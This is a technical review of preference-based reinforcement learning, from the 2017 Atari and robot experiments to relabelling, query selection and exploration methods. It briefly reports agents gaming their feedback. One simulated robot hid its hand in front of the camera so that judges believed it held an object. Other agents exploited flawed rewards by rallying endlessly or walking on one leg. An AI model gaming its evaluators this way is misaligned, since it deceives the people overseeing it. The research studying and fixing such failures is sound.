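The policy is trained with on-policy methods, using advantage actor-critic (A2C) on Atari. Sixteen copies of the agent each play five steps, the current reward model scores those 80 steps, and A2C makes the actions that did better than expected more likely. It then discards the steps and collects new ones, so every reward in an update comes from a recent version of the reward model.

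An off-policy method such as deep Q-learning (DQN) learns from a large store of past steps. If the store includes the old rewards, the policy keeps learning from scores the reward model would no longer give, unless the system recomputes them. Off-policy methods can still work. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses an agent built on DQN. On-policy methods such as A2C don't remove the problem entirely. A2C evaluates each action against a second network's estimate of future reward, and that network takes time to adjust whenever the reward model changes.

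For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. Policies tend to become less random as they learn, but TRPO's small updates normally keep enough variety in the agent's actions to keep it exploring. However, if the reward changes after the policy has settled on one way of acting, the agent may no longer try alternatives that have become better. The researchers therefore gave the policy a small bonus for acting less predictably. This bonus was the only setting of the reinforcement learning algorithms that they adjusted.

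### Results on robots and games

The eight robot tasks were balancing a pendulum and a double pendulum, reaching for a target with an arm, swimming, and moving four walking, hopping or running robots forward. Each task has a hand-written reward. The agents had no access to it, but the researchers used it to measure the agents' success and to generate simulated answers for comparison.

With 700 comparisons, agents trained on a learned reward did nearly as well on average as agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, but their training was less stable and varied more from run to run. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task. On the four-legged Ant robot, though, human answers did clearly better. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move. The hand-written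 reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

The results with human answers are weaker evidence than the simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each simulated condition but ran each task only once with human answers, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two tasks. Since learned rewards also made results more variable, a single run can't show precisely how human and simulated answers compare.

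Agents trained with 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising, because the answers contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from. A reward model tends to give positive scores to any behaviour that usually comes shortly before success, so the agent is rewarded earlier. The NeurIPS version of their paper adds two less interesting possibilities, that the rewards had a different scale and that the bonus for unpredictable actions helped. Because that bonus was part of the set-up for learned rewards, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

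The seven Atari games were harder. The table compares results, averaged over three runs, for agents trained on simulated answers and agents trained on the game's real score.

| Game | Result with simulated answers |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close to training on the real score, even with only 3,300 answers |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, though the agents improved a lot |
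| Enduro | Poor, as it was with the real score |

In most games, the agent performed about as well with 5,500 human answers as with simulated answers, or slightly worse. Its performance was often similar to that with 3,300 simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues list three possible reasons: people make mistakes, different contractors may disagree about the same run, and contractors work at uneven rates. The last problem is specific to joint learning. If many answers arrive in one burst, they all concern what the agent was doing at that time, and other stages of its training get few.

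Human answers gave very different results from simulated ones in two games, one of which was Enduro. The driver in Enduro scores by overtaking other cars, and an agent acting at random almost never does. Agents trained with A2C on the real score therefore had little to learn from, as did agents trained on simulated answers. People also preferred clips in which the agent was only getting closer to overtaking, and this guided the agent towards its first successes. The agent trained on human answers beat the A2C agents trained on the real score. Agents trained with DQN on the real score did about as well as it did, so the human answers had made up for a weakness of A2C.

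In Qbert, a character hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colour. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, although an agent trained on simulated answers eventually did nearly as well as one trained on the real score. The simulated judge compared clips of the same length, so short clips contain enough information to learn the game. Christiano and colleagues think people found them confusing. The simulated judge could read the points earned in each clip, but a person had to work out what happened from less than two seconds of play.

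In Breakout, agents trained on simulated answers scored about 20, and about 50 with enough answers. These scores are poor compared with those of agents trained on the real score, but well above random play. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), writing about the same experiments in *Learning through human feedback*, say that the system failed to work at all in Qbert and Breakout, which is too harsh for Breakout.

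Human judgement was already cheap enough to make training on human comparisons practical. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments with human answers needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. At those prices, halving the number of comparisons would save less than a third of the total.

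### Teaching behaviour that has no score

All these tasks had a reward that the researchers could have used directly. To show what the method is for, they also taught three behaviours that had none. The best known is the backflip already mentioned, performed by a simulated robot called Hopper. While a person answered the 900 queries, Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, which ran much faster than real time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was less elegant.

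The other two behaviours were moving a two-legged Cheetah robot forward on one leg, which took 800 queries to teach, and keeping a car level with other cars in Enduro instead of overtaking them, which took about 1,300. The car kept pace for much of the game but had trouble when the background changed. The researchers did all the judging for these three behaviours themselves, so the results show what informed judges can teach but not whether contractors could do the same.

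### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues made six changes to the method, one per experiment, to find out which parts mattered. These tests, called ablations, used 700 simulated answers per robot task over five runs and about 5,500 per Atari game over three runs.

In one experiment, the system asked about randomly chosen pairs instead of pairs on which the reward networks disagreed. The effect varied by task, and random queries did better in some. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) interpreted the results as showing that choosing pairs by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks. When they chose comparisons of text summaries in a similar way, it worked no better than random choice. They suspect that their reward models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained language model.

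One version of the method used a single reward network instead of an ensemble. With only one network, there is no disagreement between predictions to guide the choice of queries, so this version also had to choose them at random. Its results are therefore best compared with those of the version that kept the ensemble but chose queries at random, rather than with those of the full method.

One test removed the penalty on large parameters, leaving only dropout to keep the reward model from memorising answers. Christiano and colleagues plotted the results for this change and for the single network but drew no conclusions about either, so the paper offers less support for the penalty and the ensemble than its list of safeguards might suggest.

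When the simulated judge in the robot tasks compared single frames instead of 1.5-second clips, learning was much worse with the same number of comparisons. A longer clip gives the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on how long people take to judge it. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range.

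**Scores instead of comparisons.** The judge reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. An exact score contains more information than a choice between two clips, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards in these tasks vary greatly in size. Squared error makes the network concentrate on the clips with the largest rewards, while a comparison only requires it to score the better clip higher. On Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

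The researchers asked people to compare mainly because people find it hard to give consistent scores. But in this experiment the scores were perfectly consistent, and comparisons still worked better on the robot tasks. Part of their advantage therefore comes from how the reward model learns, regardless of human error.

### What happens when the questions stop

The remaining ablation tests joint learning. The system collected all its human preferences at the beginning of training. The reward model therefore learned only from the behaviour of a policy that had barely trained, and the policy then trained on that reward model for the rest of the run.

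This version performed poorly. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis in which a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It would then hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues attribute this to "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that how often the policy visits each situation changes as it learns. The reward model had learned from situations that the policy encountered early in training. As the policy improved, it spent more and more time in situations that nobody had judged. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy optimized only that part.

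In Pong, for example, a beginner misses the ball constantly and hardly ever wins a point. Comparisons of its clips can teach the reward model that missing is bad, but they contain few examples of winning. Suppose the reward model gives −1 for losing a point and 0 for everything else, including winning one. An endless rally then earns 0, the highest possible total. Winning a point also earns 0 but leads to a new serve and another chance to miss, so an agent that maximises this reward has a slight reason to avoid winning.

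Leike and colleagues explain the same behaviour a little differently. When feedback stops early, the reward model sometimes predicts too high a reward for situations that nobody has judged, and the agent then seeks out those situations. In Pong, this would mean that the predicted reward was too high for rallying, rather than too low for winning as in the other explanation. Either error would produce the same behaviour, because the policy depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Either error would also be corrected if a person compared a clip of a rally with a clip of a winning shot. People would probably see such clips under joint learning, because the agent would rally constantly and occasionally win a point by accident.

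The experiment's design rules out human error and a shortage of answers as explanations. The simulated judge made no mistakes. The version that stopped collecting answers had 5,000 of them in each Atari game, but the full method came close to the real score in Pong with only 3,300. The two versions differed in which behaviour the answers were about.

The evidence for this diagnosis is less direct. Christiano and colleagues did not measure how far the agent's behaviour had drifted or how the reward model's errors grew as it drifted, and the NeurIPS version reports the long rallies without this explanation. The experiment is also an especially hard test of offline reward learning, because people judged only beginner play. A fixed set of comparisons that included skilled play would have given the reward model examples of winning points.

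Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. But this feedback can correct the reward model only if people can see what has gone wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Although people were judging the current policy's behaviour, as joint learning requires, their answers rewarded this trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could more easily judge the hand's distance from the object.

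## Why a changing reward unsettles the policy, and how this is handled

New judgements correct the reward model, but each correction changes the scores the policy has been learning from. The 2017 system reduced this problem by learning only from fresh behaviour and then discarding it, which wastes experience. Later systems keep the old experience but try to remove its outdated rewards.

### Old rewards in stored experience

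An off-policy learner keeps a replay buffer of past steps. Each entry holds a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. The learner repeatedly draws entries at random to fit a Q-function, which estimates the return that follows each action. Because it reuses each step many times, it needs much less interaction with the environment than an on-policy learner. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, notes that this reuse also makes soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm, handle a changing reward poorly.

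Suppose the reward model gave a move +1 when the agent made it, and the buffer saved that number. New judgements then lower the move's reward to −0.5. If 80% of the stored copies still carry the old reward, the learner trains on an average of

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.7,$$

so the move still looks good. With 800 old copies and 200 new ones, the agent would have to make the bad move another 1,400 times before the average fell to zero. An error in the other direction can last even longer. If a move's reward rises from −0.5 to +1, the agent has already learned to avoid the move, so it adds few copies with the new reward.

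Changing even a small part of the reward can severely damage a policy's performance. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained teams of simulated agents on a task reward plus a bonus. The bonus was a weighted sum of features such as coverage and speed, and a language model chose the weights to suit a written instruction. In Simple Spread, where three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding, the team succeeded in 74.4% of episodes without the bonus. When the language model chose new weights before every episode, success fell to 15.2%, although the bonus was only about 5% as large as the task reward. The replay buffer held 5,000 episodes, each stored with rewards computed from the weights in use at the time.

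Old rewards in the buffer may not explain the whole fall. When the researchers combined the agents' value estimates in a simpler way and left the rest of the set-up unchanged, success fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%. They suggest that the value estimates also failed to keep up with the changing reward. They did not test updating the stored rewards, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

### How PEBBLE relabels its experience

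Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, combined a learned reward with SAC by recomputing every stored reward whenever the reward model changed. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any human input. Its reward is $\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$, where $s_t$ is the current situation and $s_t^{k}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the buffer. Unfamiliar situations lie far from their neighbours, so the agent earns more by visiting a wide range of them. This raises the state entropy, a measure of how evenly the visits are spread.
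2. A judge compares pairs of clips, and three reward networks train on all the comparisons so far with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the walking and running tasks, a new round of queries comes every 20,000 steps.
3. The software replaces every reward in the buffer with the new model's score. This is relabelling.
4. SAC draws steps from the buffer and updates the Q-function and the policy. The agent keeps acting, and each new step enters the buffer with the current model's score.

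The method then repeats the last three stages. In the fourth, SAC adjusts the Q-function to reduce the squared error

$$\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})\big)^2,$$

where $r_t$ is the stored reward and $\bar V(s_{t+1})$ is the estimated value of the next situation. It then shifts the policy towards actions with a high $Q$, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.

Relabelling requires no new judgements or practice, because the buffer already contains the situations and actions that the reward model scores. In the earlier example, the reward for every copy of the bad move changes to −0.5 at once. The exploration phase produces varied clips that are easier to compare than the random movements of an untrained agent, and once its steps are relabelled, they can train the policy too.

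### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on a running Cheetah, a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped, with a simulated judge and ten runs per condition. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. They compared it with a version of the 2017 system that used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm. That version did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a door, but the query budgets for the hardest two went up to 50,000. At the three to five seconds per comparison that contractors took in 2017, that many would take a person 42 to 69 hours.

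The researchers added relabelling and exploration one at a time on the Quadruped task. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly. Exploration sped up learning further and raised the final result. The test covered only one task, but it is direct evidence that old rewards in the buffer had been limiting the policy's performance.

PEBBLE's advantage over on-policy learning depends on the task. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reran both methods and measured their returns, averaged over training, as a fraction of what a policy trained on the true reward earned. On the Quadruped with 500 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.56 and the on-policy method 0.80. On a button-pressing task for a robot arm with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.66 and the on-policy method 0.18.

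Lee and colleagues also taught some behaviours themselves, spending at most an hour on each. They trained a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries, the Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200, and the Hopper to do a backflip with 50. The 2017 backflip had taken 900 queries, although nobody has compared the two flips under the same conditions. In another test, the Walker earned the maximum score on the benchmark's own reward by walking on one leg, but after 200 human queries it walked on both legs.

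### What relabelling leaves unchanged

Relabelling corrects $r_t$ in the SAC formula but not $\bar V(s_{t+1})$, which comes from a Q-function trained on the old rewards. Suppose an agent can stay in one situation indefinitely, and each step there used to earn +1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of staying is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the reward drops to −0.5, the correct value is −50. But immediately after relabelling, the Q-function trains towards

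$$-0.5 + 0.99 \times 100 = 98.5.$$

Each time the estimate reaches its target, the remaining error shrinks by only 1%, so the value of staying takes about 110 rounds to fall below zero. SAC also computes $\bar V$ from a delayed copy of the Q-function, which normally makes training steadier. With PEBBLE's settings, the delay would stretch the 110 rounds to about 44,000 updates. At SAC's usual rate of one update per step, the reward model would have changed twice more by then. The policy can improve sooner, because the Q-function only has to rank the actions correctly, even if their exact values are still wrong.

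*RIME* (2024) proves a general bound on how much errors in the learned reward can affect the values. If the reward is wrong by at most $\delta$ on average in the situations that the policy visits, the values are wrong by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on average, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The same reasoning applies to the difference between an old reward model and a new one, so even a small update can require a large change in the values.

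The policy may also be stuck in its old behaviour. Relabelling can lower the reward for bad behaviour, but it can't provide examples of better behaviour that the agent has never tried. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, describe this as policy bias. A policy that continues from its previous version tends to behave much as before, so it explores little and does not take full advantage of the new reward. They found this in on-policy training, where relabelling would not have helped because there is no buffer of old rewards.

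### Recomputing values and restarting policies

One way to update the values faster is to recalculate them from the stored steps. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, do this with a method called SEER. For tasks with a limited set of actions, SEER turns the buffer into a map in which recorded actions link one situation to the next. After each reward update, it relabels the links and works backwards through the map, so the new rewards quickly affect the values of earlier situations. It uses only actions the agent has taken, so it can't give an untried action an unrealistically high value. A penalty then keeps the main policy close to a policy based on these values.

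SEER learned a more accurate Q-function than earlier methods and performed better when labels were scarce. This is only indirect evidence about outdated values, because Bai and colleagues designed SEER mainly to prevent overestimation, and it also softens the human labels to reduce overfitting. Staying close to recorded actions could make bad behavior harder to correct.

A more drastic remedy is to discard what the agent has learned and start again. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents rely too heavily on their earliest experience even when the reward never changes. Periodically resetting part of the agent consistently improved results on Atari games and simulated robots. A learned reward adds another reason to reset, because the earliest experience also came with the least accurate rewards. A new Q-function trained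 on a relabelled buffer would learn only from the updated rewards.

After every ten queries, Kadokawa and colleagues update the reward model and train a new policy from scratch for ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot. A simulated judge then compares the new policy with earlier ones. Each round took 13 to 14 minutes, nearly all of it spent on training. The method still reached the target posture in about half the time of the best version that kept its policy between rounds, because it needed far fewer rounds.

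Besides restarting, an extra reward contributed to this result. Each new policy earns it for behaving in ways that a judge can easily tell apart from earlier behaviour. Without it, the restarted policies needed more than three times as many queries in the hardest condition, and they tended to settle on mediocre behaviour. Restarting is practical only because simulators run many robots at once. Each new policy trains on about 4.9 million steps, which would take a single physical ANYmal, acting 50 times a second, about 27 hours.

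### Making the reward change less

Another approach is to change the reward less often or more gradually. Keddouri and colleagues tried both. In one version, they kept the bonus weights fixed within each phase of training. In the other, they smoothed the weights, moving them only a fifth of the way towards the language model's latest choice each time:

$$w_t = 0.2\,w_{\text{new}} + 0.8\,w_{t-1}.$$

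The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agents succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Task | No bonus | New weights every episode | Fixed within phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 74.4 | 15.2 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
| Foraging | 0.1 | 95.0 | over 94 | 95.9 |
| StarCraft battle | 98.8 | 96.4 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Both remedies turned a harmful bonus into a useful one in Simple Spread. In the foraging task, agents almost never succeeded without the bonus, so even a constantly changing one helped a lot. The researchers suggest that a changing reward most harms agents that are already fairly competent, but they tested only one task of each kind, so they can't rule out that other differences between the tasks explain the results.

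The right amount of smoothing is also unclear. In single runs of Simple Spread, final success was 42% when the weights moved a tenth of the way, 86% for a fifth, 57.5% for three tenths and 85% for a half. This irregular pattern suggests that luck had a large influence. Smoothing also delays corrections. When the weights move a fifth of the way, about a third of the old weights' influence remains after five updates, so the policy would still receive some reward for behaviour that people had just rejected.

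Even a single change to the bonus weights can be harmful if it comes late. The researchers took a trained team with an 80% success rate, gave it one of three new sets of weights and trained it for another 5,000 episodes with those weights fixed. Success fell to 0.5% or less in every case. The bonus has a form that cannot change which policy is best while the weights stay fixed, so the new weights should not have caused the failure by making a different policy best. But the researchers report no run that resumed training with the old weights, so restarting training may have been part of the problem.

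All these results concern weights chosen by a language model, and changing them every episode is a deliberately extreme schedule. PEBBLE's reward changes only about once every 20 episodes. Kadokawa and colleagues provide some evidence about how often to update a reward learned from comparisons. For a policy that they did not restart, cutting the training between query rounds from 300 iterations to 30 reduced the total time by about 60%. Cutting it to 10 increased the total time again, because the method needed more rounds and the estimated time for a person to answer the queries began to dominate.

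Metcalf and colleagues made the reward model itself steadier. They trained it to predict the judge's choices and also, using every step in the buffer, to predict what happens after each action. The table shows returns on the same scale as before, where 1 means as good as training on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with added prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
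| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

The researchers also measured how much the predicted reward for the same stored step varied from one update to the next. With few labels, it varied less in the new method, which supports the idea that steadier rewards help. With 500 or more labels, steadiness differed little, yet the Quadruped's return nearly doubled, so the reward model must also have improved in some other way. This version of the method failed completely on two robot-arm tasks, while a variant with a different prediction loss did not.

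Metcalf and colleagues then froze the finished reward models and trained new policies on them from scratch. On the Quadruped, with more than 200 labels, the new policies outperformed the ones that had learned while the reward was changing, so the changing reward had done lasting harm there. On the Walker, the new policies usually did slightly worse.

*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues) adapts the reward model to help the Q-function, rather than leaving the Q-function to adapt to the reward model. The method copies the Q-function, gives the copy one trial update with the current rewards, and tests how well the copy's values predict the judge's choices. It then works out how the rewards should change to improve those predictions, updates the reward model accordingly, and trains the real Q-function on the new rewards. The reward model also continues to learn from the comparisons in the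 ordinary way.

The Q-function's estimates improved only slightly. On the Walker, their mean squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for PEBBLE and 0.07 for SAC with the true reward. On a door-opening task, the errors were 0.48, 0.52 and 0.45, respectively. The differences from PEBBLE are no larger than the variation between runs. Performance improved more clearly when labels were scarce. Metcalf and colleagues found the same on the Walker, where the method scored 0.38 and PEBBLE 0.21 with 50 labels, but 0.77 and 0.74 with 500. They also warn that the method may let the policy bias the reward it learns from.

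*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) uses a different technique that is also called "meta-learning". It trains a reward model on many earlier tasks so that the model can adapt to a new one after a few comparisons. Starting with a better reward model could make later corrections smaller, but the technique is meant to reduce the number of queries rather than to repair outdated values.

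### Is relabelling still standard?

Relabelling remains the usual choice for systems that combine a learned reward with a replay buffer. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics method, adds a learned correction to a fixed reward supplied by the designer, but it still relabels the whole buffer after each round of queries. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, use relabelling for the same reason as Lee and colleagues. Their agent controls the lights at a simulated junction, and a language model compares its results every 5,000 steps. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) keeps the general design of updating the reward model and the policy in turn. It uses SAC to train a simulated robot arm, which is judged by a model that interprets images.

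Robotics researchers can also avoid relabelling. Fast simulators make it practical to train on-policy and restart, as Kadokawa and colleagues do. For physical robots, *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no learned reward model. The robot receives a fixed reward for completing its task, and a person takes control when it goes wrong. If the Q-function rates the robot's intended action above the person's correction, the method lowers the values of the poor actions that led up to the intervention. Those values were inflated because every action in a successful attempt received credit for the result, not because the reward changed. The method's average success rate over five tasks was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for an earlier method that also used human interventions.

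## Choosing which behaviour people are asked to judge

Relabelling gives old experience the newest scores, but the quality of those scores depends on the judgements used to train the reward model. The model is reliable near behaviour that people have judged and can be badly wrong elsewhere. People can compare only clips that some version of the policy has produced, so the policy limits what they can judge. If the reward model scores a promising way of walking too low, the policy avoids it, so no clips of it appear and nobody can correct the score. If the model scores a bad gait too high, the policy produces plenty of clips of it, but people can correct the score only if the software shows them some of those clips.

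### Rules for choosing queries

Typically the software draws many random pairs of clips, scores each pair and sends the highest-scoring pairs to the judge. In the table, $p_k$ is the probability that the judge prefers clip A, as predicted by network $k$ in an ensemble of $K$ networks, and $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities. The entropy $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures how uncertain a prediction is.

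| Rule | Value of a pair | Pairs it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None |
| Disagreement | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2$ | The networks make different predictions |
| Entropy | $H(p)$ for a single prediction $p$ | The prediction is close to 50–50 |
| Information gain | $H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$ | Each network is confident, but they contradict one another |
| Closeness to the policy | None, but all pairs come from the latest episodes | The agent still behaves this way |

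Choosing queries by entropy can waste them on ties. If three networks all predict 0.5, they all rate the clips as equally good. The entropy of their average prediction is at its maximum of 0.69, but the disagreement and the information gain are both zero. If the networks instead predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average and its entropy stay the same, but the disagreement rises to 0.11 and the information gain to 0.25. Shin used both disagreement and information gain to choose queries from stored behaviour.

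The evidence for these rules is mixed. Metcalf and colleagues used disagreement in all their experiments because it had reliably produced the best policies among the rules in *B-Pref*. In the 2017 ablations, however, random queries did better on some tasks. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several judges with different priorities, tested entropy by picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. This worked only modestly better than random choice, and the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered much more.

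### Query-Policy Alignment

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for these weak gains. A query can give the reward model a lot of information about behaviour that the agent no longer produces, which does little to improve the policy. They call this query-policy misalignment.

Hu and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a flat square from one corner to the other. PEBBLE made eight queries in total, each about a pair of five-step clips. When it chose clips at random or by disagreement, the clips typically showed places that the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent clips instead made the agent learn much better. On three walking and running tasks, they also calculated that the current policy was unlikely to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE selected. Restricting queries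 to recent behaviour raised both this likelihood and the agent's returns, with no other change to the method.

Their full method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), makes three changes to PEBBLE:

1. It picks queries at random from the last 10 episodes on most tasks, and from the last 30 or 60 for the robot arm. PEBBLE picked from the last 100. QPA also needs only one reward network, since it doesn't measure disagreement.
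2. While judgements are arriving, half of the experience used to train the Q-function comes from the same recent episodes and half from the whole replay buffer.
3. It cuts each judged pair of 50-step clips into 20 shorter pairs with the same label, which gives the reward model more examples.

The first two changes follow from a bound like the one in *RIME*, with an extra term for the Q-function's fitting error. The bound doesn't include errors in places the policy never visits.

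The table shows average results over five runs with a simulated judge. The first four rows give returns and the last two give success rates in percent. SURF extends PEBBLE by also training the reward model on its own confident predictions.

| Task | Queries | SAC with true reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
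| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 91.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 65.0 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100 | 79.6 | 50.0 | 84.4 |

On the Walker, QPA scored 672 with 60 queries, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. The robot-arm results are much weaker evidence. On the drawer task, the two methods differed by 7 percentage points, but the standard deviation was over 40 points for both. When Hu and colleagues added the three changes one at a time, asking about recent behaviour helped on its own, but the best results also required the change to how the Q-function was trained.

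The researchers then tested whether including some queries about older behaviour would help. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer and the rest from recent episodes, performance on the walking and running tasks fell. They conclude that searching the buffer for better behaviour wastes judgements, because it finds good clips only by chance.

That is a reason not to ask people about old episodes, but it leaves open whether they should see unfamiliar behaviour. Old episodes come mostly from worse policies, so they are unlikely to contain better behaviour. QPA also depends on SAC to produce new behaviour, and it performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed SAC's bonus for randomness. If the query buffer is very small, the clips in it may be too alike for a comparison to be informative.

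QPA's reward model may also go out of date quickly. On the Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than SAC with the true reward, then stopped improving once the queries ended. When queries continued throughout training, QPA finished ahead of SAC on the running task. A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy presumably needs new judgements as the policy changes.

In a small test, two people answered 100 queries about the Cheetah, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The simulated judge compared only forward speed, so it had preferred a Cheetah that moved forward lying down to one that stood still, a choice people would not normally make.

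### Asking about responses that might be the best

A language model can write many responses to one prompt, and software can then choose which two to show people. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing the pair. They trained only a reward model and left the language model, Google's Gemini Nano, unchanged. The reward model was an ensemble of ten small networks that used Nano's internal representation of each response. In every round, Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the software picked one pair per prompt. A separate reward model, built on the larger Gemini Pro, simulated the human choices.

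The standard practice, passive exploration, picks two responses at random. Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty. Infomax picks the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most, which is the disagreement rule. Double Thompson sampling works as follows:

1. Draw one of the ten networks at random and take its favourite response.
2. Draw a network at random again and take its favourite.
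3. If the two responses are the same, repeat the second step up to 30 times, then pick the second response at random.

To test each reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of 100 responses to new prompts and compared its choice with an ordinary response from Nano. Double Thompson sampling produced the best reward model. With about 3,000 queries, it matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind.

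Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax uses queries on responses already known to be poor. The networks' estimates of how bad a response is may differ, but if none of them ranks it first, double Thompson sampling will almost never select it for a query. QPA also selects queries about behaviour that affects what the agent will do, but it uses a different method.

The tenfold saving may not carry over to joint learning. Nano never changed, so the judgements did not affect which responses were available later. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 study, which does update the language model, also selects queries for the information they provide.

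### When better behaviour never appears

No query rule can select behaviour that the policy doesn't produce. If a language model writes the best response once in 100,000 attempts, 1,000 pairs of responses have a 2% chance of including it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that passive exploration can fail for a very long time even if a judge compares fresh responses in every round. Their example has only two possible responses, and the original model almost never gives the better one. Training includes the usual penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model. With a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does, the policy remains clearly worse than the best one for at least

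$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. This is about 260 rounds for $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$. The best values for InstructGPT were in this range, according to Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. A small $\beta$ allows the best policy to rely on a response that the original model hardly ever writes, and such a response takes a long time to turn up by chance.

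The usual remedy in reinforcement learning theory is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view of the world that fits the data so far. The agent earns a high reward if that view is right and learns something useful if it is wrong.

Xie and colleagues add optimism to direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model also serves as its own reward model. The implied score of a response $y$ is $\beta\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$, plus a constant for each prompt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. In each round of their method, XPO, the current policy writes one response, the original model writes another, and a judge picks the better. The next policy minimises

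$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-)}\right),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the original model's response in round $i$, $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first is the exploration bonus, with strength $\alpha$. It lowers the probability of the kind of response that the original model writes, so other responses become more likely unless the comparisons count against them.

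To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, XPO needs a number of comparisons that grows roughly as

$$\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

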